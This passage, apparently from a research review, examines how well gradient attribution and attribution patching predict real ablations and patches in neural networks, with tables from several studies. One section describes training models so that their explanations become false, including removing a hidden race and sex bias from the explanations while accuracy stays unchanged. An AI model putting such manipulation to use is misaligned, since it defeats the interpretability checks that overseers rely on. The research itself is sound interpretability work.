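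Absent features have the same effect as black pixels. In a linear network with a single weight matrix and 40 input features, we can treat each column of the matrix as a component. If only two features are active, the other 38 components have an attribution of zero before and after we randomise the matrix. The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions is therefore above 0.998, even if the two active components swap ranks. Gradient attribution clearly fails the sanity check here, although the network is linear and so every attribution equals the true effect of ablation.

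An attribution can also pass the test and be wrong. Randomising the weight of a saturated sigmoid would greatly change the first-order estimate, but this wouldn't make the original estimate more accurate.

The study by Adebayo and colleagues is therefore weak support for abandoning attributions in parameter decomposition. Its tests can expose a method that ignores the network, but a method that multiplies a component by the network's own gradient does not ignore it. The study also does not measure how closely an attribution matches an ablation, which APD depends on. The occlusion results of Binder and colleagues are better evidence because they show that gradients poorly predict the effect of a removal, but they concern patches of photographs in deep classifiers, not components of small networks.

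### A sanity check for components

An equivalent test for components could not assume that every attribution should change. The hand-coded network with four functions would be a good first test case, because its right decomposition is known and no two functions share a neuron. We could randomise the weights of one function and put the new weights into that function's component, so that the components still add up to the network. We would compute each component's attribution and the exact effect of ablating it, both before and after the change. Attributions should change where the ablation effects change and stay the same elsewhere. A version of the label test would compare two networks trained on different targets, again checking the attributions against the ablation effects.

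The test also needs controls. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with a random ranking and an edge detector. For components, the controls could be a random ranking, a ranking by length, and a ranking by attributions computed from a randomised network. If the real attributions predict the ablation effects no better than these, the trained network's gradient adds nothing useful to the selection.

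Researchers would have to run this comparison during training to find out whether attribution made APD fragile, especially near the start, when selections matter most. The most informative measurement would be the share of APD's selections that change when exact ablation effects replace the attributions. In the superposition network with 40 features, APD trains 50 components on batches of 2,048 inputs, so one check takes 102,400 ablations. The network is very small, so occasional checks would take little compute. Ablating components one at a time would miss redundant pairs, so the check should also ablate random groups and compare the effect on each output with the sum of the group's signed estimates for that output.

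## How closely does attribution patching match real interventions?

Researchers can test gradient attribution more directly on language models than on photographs, by replacing one internal activation, running the model again and comparing the measured change with the gradient estimate. They have done this for thousands of attention heads, neurons and layers. The agreement ranges from nearly perfect to nonexistent, depending on the model, the task and the size of the part they replace.

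### Activation patching and its cost

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. In an example from Nanda, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The next step is to run one prompt again, replace a single activation with its stored value from the other prompt, and let the later layers recompute. If n is the activation, x the prompt being run, x′ the other prompt and m a measure of the output, then

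effect of patching n = m(x, with n set to n(x′)) − m(x).

A common choice for m is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities, so here m would be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Both prompts call for a name in the same place, so the parts of the model that handle grammar should behave alike on both, and the patch isolates the parts that track who gave the bag. Patching results depend on both the measure and the way the prompt is corrupted, so Zhang and Nanda (2024) compared several of each in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

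The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original activation, much as ablation does. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, patching either one by itself has no effect in the first test but has an effect in the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the names for these experiments.

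Each patch takes one run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 runs. For single neurons, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs again.

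### One backward pass for every part

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with the first-order estimate

effect of patching n ≈ ∇ₙm(x) · (n(x′) − n(x)).

APD uses the same formula for components, with the removed component in place of the change in activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives every n(x) and n(x′), and one backward pass on x gives every gradient. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation in the GPT-2 XL example above by a factor of about 30,000.

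Nanda's original comparison used the task with names in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads, the queries, keys and values inside them, and the outputs of most layers. They were bad for the first MLP layer (an MLP is a block of neurons that follows an attention layer) and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Layer normalisation explains much of attribution patching's error on the residual stream. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on the other, and the output is the first coordinate after the model divides the stream by its length. Patching the second stream into the first prompt lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the estimate is 0, because the gradient at (1, 0) is zero: stretching the vector doesn't change the rescaled version,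 and a tiny sideways step barely affects its first coordinate. If we treat the length as a constant, the gradient becomes (1, 0) and the estimate is (1, 0) · (−1, 1) = −1, which is exact. A single head usually contributes only a small part of the stream, so patching it barely changes the stream's direction and the ordinary gradient works well.

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the model's token embedding table. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and the model never has to process a point halfway between two of them, so there is little reason to expect a linear approximation of the layer to be accurate when one token is swapped for another.

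Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses and choose which activations to test with real patches. For this purpose, false negatives are worse than false positives, because real patching soon reveals the false positives.

### How poor estimates can find good circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge in a model by attribution patching and kept the highest-scoring edges. They compared this method with automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which decides which edges to prune by actually patching them. They tested both against circuits already identified by researchers for three tasks: completing a sentence with a name, continuing a year range, and completing the documentation of a Python function. Attribution patching recovered the known edges better on two of the tasks, and a version of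 ACDC did better on the third.

Its individual estimates were nevertheless poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't show this, because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, which gives a slope of about a half even when estimates and true effects have the same spread. Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimation for the few edges with very high scores. As they gradually moved the activation for one of these edges towards its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overstated the total effect.

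Overstating a large effect does no harm when the task is to pick out important edges, because an edge with a true effect of 0.5 stays in the circuit if its estimate is 1. On the task with names, only six edges from outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. ACDC measures each effect exactly, but in a network it has already partly pruned, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits used as the answer key were also imperfect. They got better results on the Python task by running the gradient method first and then ACDC on the edges that remained.

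### Correcting the known failures

In 2024 Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with other fast methods, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the model runs each method needed to find the parts with the largest effects and confirm each one by real patching. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than patching parts in random order, in blocks, or in random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

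Their improved version, AtP\*, makes two corrections. The first is the exact recomputation of the softmax described earlier, for patches that change a query or a key. With A for the attention weights, the estimate becomes

effect ≈ Σⱼ ∂m/∂Aⱼ · (Aⱼ after the patch − Aⱼ before).

In the earlier example of a head with two words scoring 10 and 0, suppose a patch lowers the first score to 0. The plain gradient predicts that attention to the first word will fall by 0.00045, whereas AtP\* starts from the true fall of 0.49995. Correcting all queries and keys this way adds less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt that asks which country a city is in, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components in the largest model.

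The second correction, GradDrop, blocks gradients one layer at a time, as described earlier, which stops direct and indirect effects from cancelling. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both corrections for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for attention parts and plain attribution patching for neurons.

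They also test for parts with large effects that the estimates missed. They set aside the 1,024 parts with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the others. If a part has a large effect, the subsets that contain it should give different results on average from those that don't. A statistical test uses these differences to put an upper bound on the effects of the remaining parts, for example by showing with 99% confidence that none is above a certain size. The calculation assumes that the effects of different parts roughly add up, so strong interactions between parts could distort the bound.

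All of these results concern ranks. Kramár and colleagues say that they present no evidence on how closely the sizes of the estimates match the true effects.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope over the whole change instead of measuring it only at the start. For an activation that moves from n to n′, the attribution is

(n′ − n) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(n + s(n′ − n)) ds,

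where s runs from 0 (unpatched) to 1 (fully patched). In practice the integral is an average over a handful of points. If only this activation moves, the integral equals the exact effect of the patch, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But every point on the path takes a forward and a backward pass, and patching the activation takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients only save computation if many activations can share the same passes.

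In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) computed gradients at ten points between the original and patched activations. They moved many activations within a layer at once, as long as none depended on another, so the amount of computation grows with the number of points multiplied by the depth of the model. They applied the method to sparse autoencoder features in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most of these features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, roughly where Nanda had found it unreliable.

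Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used a single path for the whole model. They blended the word vectors of the two prompts in five steps and averaged the gradients, which takes about five times as much compute as plain attribution patching, however deep the model is. But all the activations change together along this path, which causes the same halving as in the earlier network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3. Suppose a model multiplies two activations that are 2 and 3 on one prompt and both 0 on the other. Patching the first alone lowers the output from 6 to 0. The plain gradient uses a slope of 3 and correctly gives −6. Along the shared path, the second activation shrinks too, so the average slope is 1.5 and the attribution is −3.

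The choice of baseline also determines which intervention is being estimated. Marks and colleagues used the value from a second prompt when they had one and zero otherwise. For a parameter component, zero is the natural baseline because the aim is to predict the effect of ablating it. Integrating gradients along a separate path for each component would then take more compute than ablating it. A shared path that shrinks all the weights together takes little compute, but it runs into the halving problem again. Integrated gradients is therefore a less attractive repair for APD than Braun and colleagues' suggestion implies.

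Hanna and colleagues tested their method by running GPT-2 small with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit and measuring how much of the original behaviour survived. They call this faithfulness, which is unrelated to APD's faithfulness loss. On six tasks, circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Both kinds overlapped strongly with circuits from earlier work, so a few missing edges can evidently break a circuit that looks nearly complete. Circuits built from exact effects were still sometimes more faithful than either.

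### What the benchmark measures

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and measures the share of the model's logit difference that each one recovers. The score is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best. The table gives the scores on the task with names.

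| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, path over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, path over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

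Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over inputs perform best on average, but the margin is small. Across all eleven combinations of model and task on this measure, where lower is better, that method averages 0.068 and plain attribution patching averages 0.075. Without Qwen on the names task, the order reverses, with integrated gradients over inputs at 0.073 and plain attribution patching at 0.068. On the hardest task, a set of science questions for Llama, plain attribution patching scored 0.18 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.22 and 0.37.

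Surprisingly, exact effects produced much worse circuits in Qwen than the gradient estimates meant to approximate them. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the chance that a true edge ranked above a false one was 0.28 with exact effects, 0.44 with random scores and 0.73 with plain attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which method best predicts a single intervention, though it is good for judging which finds useful circuits.

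In a later competition on the same benchmark (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025), the methods that worked particularly well combined several sets of scores or filtered out parts with unstable contributions.

### Changing the backward pass

A different repair keeps the cost of a single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. Relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. In their main experiment they changed three things:

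- They treated the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, as in the residual stream example above.
- At each neuron, they replaced the slope of the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input.
- Where a model multiplies two activations in a gate, they halved the result so as not to count the effect twice. Only the Qwen and Gemma models have such gates.

The second change helps where an activation function is flat. The GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, has its minimum of −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, where its slope is zero. Setting that input to zero raises the output by 0.17. The ratio predicts this change exactly, whereas the gradient predicts no change. A patch usually moves the input to a nonzero value, and in that case the ratio is only an approximation.

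Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 prompt pairs for the task with names. Each cell of the table gives two correlations with the measured effects, first for plain attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
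| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Plain attribution patching matches real interventions very closely for attention outputs in most of these models, but no simple rule predicts where it fails. It does much worse in GPT-2 large than in GPT-2 medium, yet it does well in Gemma2-2B, which is bigger than both. The near-zero correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large may overstate the error, because a few extreme values can sharply lower this kind of correlation. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found bad estimates only in the first MLP layer, yet the correlation for that model's MLP outputs is just 0.20.

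RelP is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which suggests that much of the error comes from a few identifiable operations that a different backward pass can handle. But correlation does not measure scale, and would still be 1 if every estimate were ten times too small. RelP also leaves much unexplained in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the error directly. In most of their tests, the parts were attention heads. They averaged the absolute error over the five parts with the largest true effects, then divided it by the range of the true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error ranged from 7% to 69% for plain attribution patching. It varied more with the task than with the size of the model, and was 15–22% on the task with names, 7–44% on comparing numbers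 and 42–69% on recalling facts. Part of the difference between tasks may come from how they corrupted the inputs, since they swapped names in the first task and inserted a random word in the other two.

They then added the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation. A multi-step version splits the patch into five smaller moves and corrects each one. These are the errors for some of the smaller models:

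| Model and task | Plain gradient | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 15% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

The first two rows show what we would expect if curvature caused the error. The last three are odd because two different numerical methods agree closely with each other but not with the measurement. Zhang and Wang moved each head along its own path, so integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Ten points may be too few for a very irregular path, but then the two methods would probably disagree. It seems more likely that the estimates and the patches differ in some other way. If so, the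 largest figures overstate the error due to the straight-line assumption.

Zhang and Wang trace the error to the layers after the patched part. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the model's output with respect to that neuron. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. This counts against any repair that uses only the nonlinearity next to a component. GIM, the attention method from Edin and colleagues, had larger errors than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks in this comparison, though its designers built it to find good circuits, not to predict the effects of single heads.

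The curvature correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes per head. Patching the head takes only one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so it is hard to see when the correction would be preferable.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors of attribution patching follow a pattern. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component with errors on some prompts usually had errors of the same sign on others. Within a single prompt, many components' errors also shared a sign. The paper's method therefore patches a small representative sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computation to check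 the largest estimates.

Corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error in effects averaged over many prompts on the fact-recall task. On the name task, the same approach increased the error in one Qwen model by 52%, probably because components were measured mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

Averaging over a batch can't remove recurring errors, so these results make Bushnaq and colleagues' concern about systematic errors in APD's attributions more plausible. However, the evidence comes from heads and neurons, not from parameter components.

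In one recent case, attribution patching failed even to rank the effects correctly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.09 and a rank correlation of 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for changing a direction in the instruction than for any other kind of change, but the real effect was negative.

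### Ranking well and measuring well

An estimate can rank parts well and still be wrong about the size of their effects. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found an error of 52% for the top heads but a Kendall rank correlation of 0.72, the highest they report, which means that about 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. The lowest correlation, 0.35 in Pythia-410M, corresponds to about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

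Screening requires only a good ranking, because the researcher then patches a generous number of the top-ranked parts, which corrects the estimated effect sizes and removes false alarms. More accurate estimates may therefore help little. Zhang and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates, followed by patching to check them, recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so their correction could add almost nothing to the list.

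Relying on a fixed cutoff without checking is riskier, because it can exclude important heads. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the task with names. It missed L4H11, a head that detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect. The gradient underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4, which dropped the head to 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 would have lost it, though patching the top 30 would have found it.

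Like the researcher with the fixed cutoff, APD needs only a ranking. But it never checks its selections by ablation, so it trains components it selected by mistake instead of discarding them. Its ranking is also harder to get right than the ones in these studies, because it has to hold across a whole batch of inputs. And its components can fill a large share of a small network, so they are less like single heads than like whole layers and residual streams, where attribution patching does badly.

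When attributions are part of a loss, their sizes must be accurate, because training balances each attribution against how much worse the output becomes. If the gradient underestimated a component's effect as badly as it did L4H11's, the penalty for using that component would be less than a quarter of what it should be.

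## What happens when the attribution itself is optimised?

APD uses attributions only to select components, but an appendix to the paper describes another version that minimises them. Braun and colleagues did not explore it thoroughly, because in early tests it worked worse than the top-k version "for unknown reasons". They give no results for it, but its formulas suggest some ways it could fail.

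### Penalising attributions in APD

The idea comes from data compression. Suppose we want to record the attributions of 100 components on one input, with 8 bits for each. Listing them all takes 800 bits. If only three are nonzero, we can list those three with their positions, which takes about 44 bits. A component of higher rank takes more bits to describe, so the ideal loss would count the components with nonzero attributions and add up their ranks. Neither quantity has a useful derivative. The penalty version therefore replaces them with

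minimality penalty = Σ_c A_c(x)^p

simplicity penalty = Σ_c A_c(x)^p · R(P_c),

where A_c(x) is the attribution, p is at most 1, and R is the same substitute for rank as before, the sum of a component's singular values, each raised to a power. The faithfulness loss stays the same. This version has no k, so the researcher doesn't need to guess how many components an input uses.

None of the losses in the penalty version involves running the network with a component removed, so the attribution is the only evidence of which components the output depends on. The top-k version does remove components, because at every step it is trained to reproduce the output from the selected components alone.

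Braun and colleagues don't give the following explanation, which is inferred from the formulas. Because the target network's gradients on an input are fixed, a component's estimated effect on each output is linear in the component, so any component perpendicular to all the output gradients has zero attribution. The superposition network with 40 features has 400 weights and 40 outputs, so on any one input at least 360 independent directions have zero attribution. This is mostly desirable, because a component that an input doesn't use should have zero attribution. It becomes a problem in directions where the attribution is zero but removing the component still changes the output.

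This example uses the same network as before, which multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. For an input of 1, the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). The table compares three decompositions with both powers set to 1.

| Components | Attributions | Minimality penalty | Simplicity penalty | Effect of ablating each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 12 | 12 | 60 | 6 |
| (4, 0) and (−2, 3) | 12 and 0 | 12 | 48 | 12 and 6 |
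| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | 6 and 6 | 12 | 30 | 6 and 6 |

The decomposition in the middle row is useless. It contains a weight of −2 that the network doesn't have, and ablating the component (−2, 3) reduces the output from 6 to 0 although its attribution is zero. The decomposition still has a lower total penalty than the single component (2, 3), because the simplicity penalty is also multiplied by the attribution, so the complexity of (−2, 3) adds nothing to the total. The attribution of (−2, 3) is zero on every input, since the gradient always has the same direction in this network. The top-k version with k = 1 would reveal the problem, because it would select (4, 0) and produce an output of 0 instead of 6.

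The bottom row has the lowest penalties, but it splits the mechanism by layer. Setting both powers to 0.9 makes the minimality penalty favour fewer active components. If that penalty then has more than about 15 times the weight of the simplicity penalty, the useless decomposition beats the other two.

The minimality penalties in the table are equal because the components must add up to θ. For any single output, their signed attributions therefore add up to ∇f · θ, which training cannot change. With p = 1, the penalty is the same however the components share this total, as long as no attribution is negative.

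On a saturated input, the total attribution to divide among the components is close to zero. In the earlier sigmoid example, the total was over 400 times as large for the input on which the network depended less on the weight. With p = 1, the penalty pushes on the components over 400 times as hard on that input, so they would end up reflecting the inputs where the function is steep.

Other explanations do not involve inaccurate attributions. When p is below 1, the slope of A^p grows without limit as A approaches zero, so training pushes hardest, relative to their size, on the components that already have the smallest attributions. Small random differences at the start could then become permanent. No published experiment distinguishes between these possibilities. Bushnaq and colleagues later kept a penalty of the same form in SPD, but applied it to a learned causal importance that they test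 with random ablations during training.

### Changing the explanation without changing the behaviour

In APD, training can change the components but not the network. When training can also change the network, it can alter the attributions much more freely. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this deliberately. They took three image classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on

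loss = classification loss + λ × (distance between the saliency map and a false target).

One of their false targets was a map that highlighted the frame of the picture, whatever the picture contained. Another gave low scores to the pixels that had originally scored highest, and a third moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. In a harder test, they combined pictures of elephants and fire engines and tried to swap the explanations for the two classes.

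Heo and colleagues ran the first three manipulations against two kinds of map, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, in all three classifiers. On 10,000 new images, more than half of the maps met their criterion for success in 17 of the 18 combinations. For example, the GradCAM maps of ResNet50 highlighted the frame in 97% of cases. The swap worked for about 95% of images in VGG19 when they trained against relevance propagation, but almost never in DenseNet121. Across all the manipulations, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The success rates depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose partly by looking at the maps, so the exact percentages mean little, but many of the maps changed too much for a different cutoff to alter the result.

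Plain gradients were too noisy for most of these experiments, so Heo and colleagues mainly used them to test whether manipulating other attribution methods also changed the gradient maps. Training a network so that relevance propagation highlighted the frame also changed its plain gradient maps in 67% of cases for VGG19 and 81% for ResNet50. Training these two networks so that GradCAM highlighted the frame had no such effect. For DenseNet121, the rates for the two kinds of training were 88% and 92%, but these are hard to interpret without a rate for the original network.

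A manipulated network might have begun to use the frame, in which case the new map would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for one DenseNet121 whose highest-scoring pixels they had suppressed. They deleted pixels in the order given by the original map and measured how quickly the network's score for its prediction fell. The original and manipulated networks gave almost identical curves. Deleting pixels in the order given by the manipulated map lowered the score more slowly than deleting them at random. The network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, but its map had become worse than random at identifying them. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that training on an attribution can change the attribution without changing the behaviour it should measure.

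Someone could optimise a model's attributions to hide a bias. Heo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict income from census data, and its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. Further training removed both from the explanations and left the accuracy essentially unchanged.

Averaging gradients over several points, as SmoothGrad does, made manipulation harder. Training the plain gradient map of VGG19 to highlight the frame changed the SmoothGrad maps convincingly only after the network had lost around 10% of its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among its five best guesses. This may be because changing the average slope over a region requires a larger change to the function than changing the slope at one point, which can be done locally.

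These experiments deliberately optimised for false attribution maps. A researcher who penalises attributions to simplify a network has a different aim, and training may well achieve it by making the network simpler. But the loss has the same form, and nothing in it distinguishes a network that has become simpler from one whose attributions only make it look simpler.

### Gradients that can be anything

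Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a short proof that the gradient of a single logit can be anything without any change in the classifier's predictions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount is a function g(x) of the input. But the gradient of each logit then changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

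Suppose two classes have logits 2x and 0. At x = 1, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Adding −2x to both logits gives 0 and −2x, and the probability is still 0.88, but the gradient of the first logit has fallen from 2 to 0. Training with a penalty on that gradient could make this change and reduce the penalty to zero, although the classifier depends on x exactly as before.

The gradient of the classification loss doesn't have this problem, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. But this gradient can still be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a small, fast ripple, like the one in the earlier SmoothGrad example, can give the loss any slope while barely changing its value. They add that the loss and its gradient are close to zero for examples the network classifies confidently, so noise left over from training can easily dominate the gradient there.

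A decomposition of a fixed network can't add a function to the logits, but the choice of output still affects the attributions. If a component adds 5 to every logit of a language model, it has a large attribution for the logits but no effect on the predicted words. Ablation would be just as misleading if we measured the change in the logits, so the remedy is to measure the change in the probabilities.

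Gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients reflect what images of a class usually look like, rather than how the network tells classes apart. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that made the gradients fit the distribution of images better or worse. They then used each version's gradients to rank pixels by relevance, replaced the least relevant pixels with the average pixel value, and measured how well an ordinary ResNet still classified the images.

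Gradients from the network that fitted the images better were a better guide to which pixels the ordinary ResNet uses than the ResNet's own gradients. The same was true of gradients from a network trained with a simple penalty on gradient size. This is a problem for gradient attribution, because a network's own gradients should be the best guide to the pixels it uses. Part of the reason may be that the regularised networks have smoother gradients, while noise in the ordinary ResNet's gradients hides some of the information they contain.

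The experiment also shows that an objective made of derivatives can be unstable. The extra terms included the trace of the second derivatives, which training could reduce towards minus infinity by placing an infinitely sharp peak at every training image. To prevent this, Srinivas and Fleuret penalised the square of the trace. When they made the penalty ten times weaker than in their main experiments, accuracy fell from 72% to 34%. Without any of the extra terms, it was 78%.

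### Why ReLU networks make this harder

Training on a loss that contains a gradient with respect to the input requires second derivatives, because each weight update depends on how changing the weight would change that gradient. In a ReLU network, an important part of this information is missing.

A neuron that computes ReLU(wx + b) with w = 2, b = −1.9 and x = 1 is active, because the ReLU's input is 0.1. Its output has a slope of 2 with respect to x. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the neuron off and reduce the slope to 0. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, because the slope stays at 2 until the neuron switches off. Gradient descent on the slope would therefore leave b unchanged, though it could still reduce the slope by lowering w, which equals the slope while the neuron is active.

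Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, restores the missing derivative. With β = 10, the neuron's slope is 2 × σ(1) = 1.46, and the derivative of that slope with respect to b is 3.9, so lowering b now lowers the slope gradually. Srinivas and Fleuret used softplus with β = 10 in all their networks because the second derivatives they needed would otherwise have been zero.

Training can still work despite the missing derivatives, though with less information. Weights such as w still receive a training signal, and the softmax at the end of a classifier is smooth. Heo and colleagues manipulated classifiers that use ReLUs, and the networks in the first successful example below use them too.

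The attribution penalty in APD does not require second derivatives. Its attributions use gradients from the fixed target network, so differentiating an attribution with respect to a component requires only those gradients. Second derivatives would be needed if the attributions came from the network formed by the components, as they did in the top-k experiment with five features, and the loss penalised them directly.

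### Penalties that changed what a network uses

Minimising a gradient has also worked well. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wanted classifiers to ignore misleading features that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)².

Here x_nd is feature d of example n, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and A_nd is 1 if a person has marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty makes the gradient small for irrelevant features. It doesn't make the gradient large for relevant ones, because a good classifier should have small gradients far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be elsewhere.

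One test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added to a corner of each. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient at the squares raised the test accuracy to that level.

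A second dataset combined iris measurements with tumour measurements, so that either set was enough to predict the label. The ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test data. The network trained with the penalty on the iris measurements had almost the same accuracy whether or not they were removed.

Randomising the squares and removing the iris measurements changed the inputs directly, so these tests show that the networks had stopped relying on the misleading features. A network that still used the shade of the square to choose a digit, and had only flattened its output around each training image, would have failed when the squares were randomised. The setting was favourable, though, because each task could be solved another way and a person had marked which features to ignore, whereas a decomposition method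 has no such labels.

The penalty's effect also depended on its weight, λ. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. Being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a much larger λ the network did no better than guessing. In another experiment, they trained a series of networks and penalised each one for using the features that earlier ones had relied on. The second network recovered the normal accuracy on the digits with squares, without any labels from a person, but some of the last ones went back to using the squares.

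### Replacing the plain gradient in the loss

If saturation is the problem, an attribution that accounts for it should make a better objective. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, tested this by minimising functions of what they call expected gradients. These are integrated gradients averaged over many baselines, with each baseline x′ drawn at random from the training data:

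attribution of feature i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′).

The average is over x′ and over α between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients can take hundreds of gradient calculations per example, which is too slow for training. Here, one random draw of x′ and α per example at each step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

Erion and colleagues tried three penalties, and compared each with a similar penalty on plain gradients:

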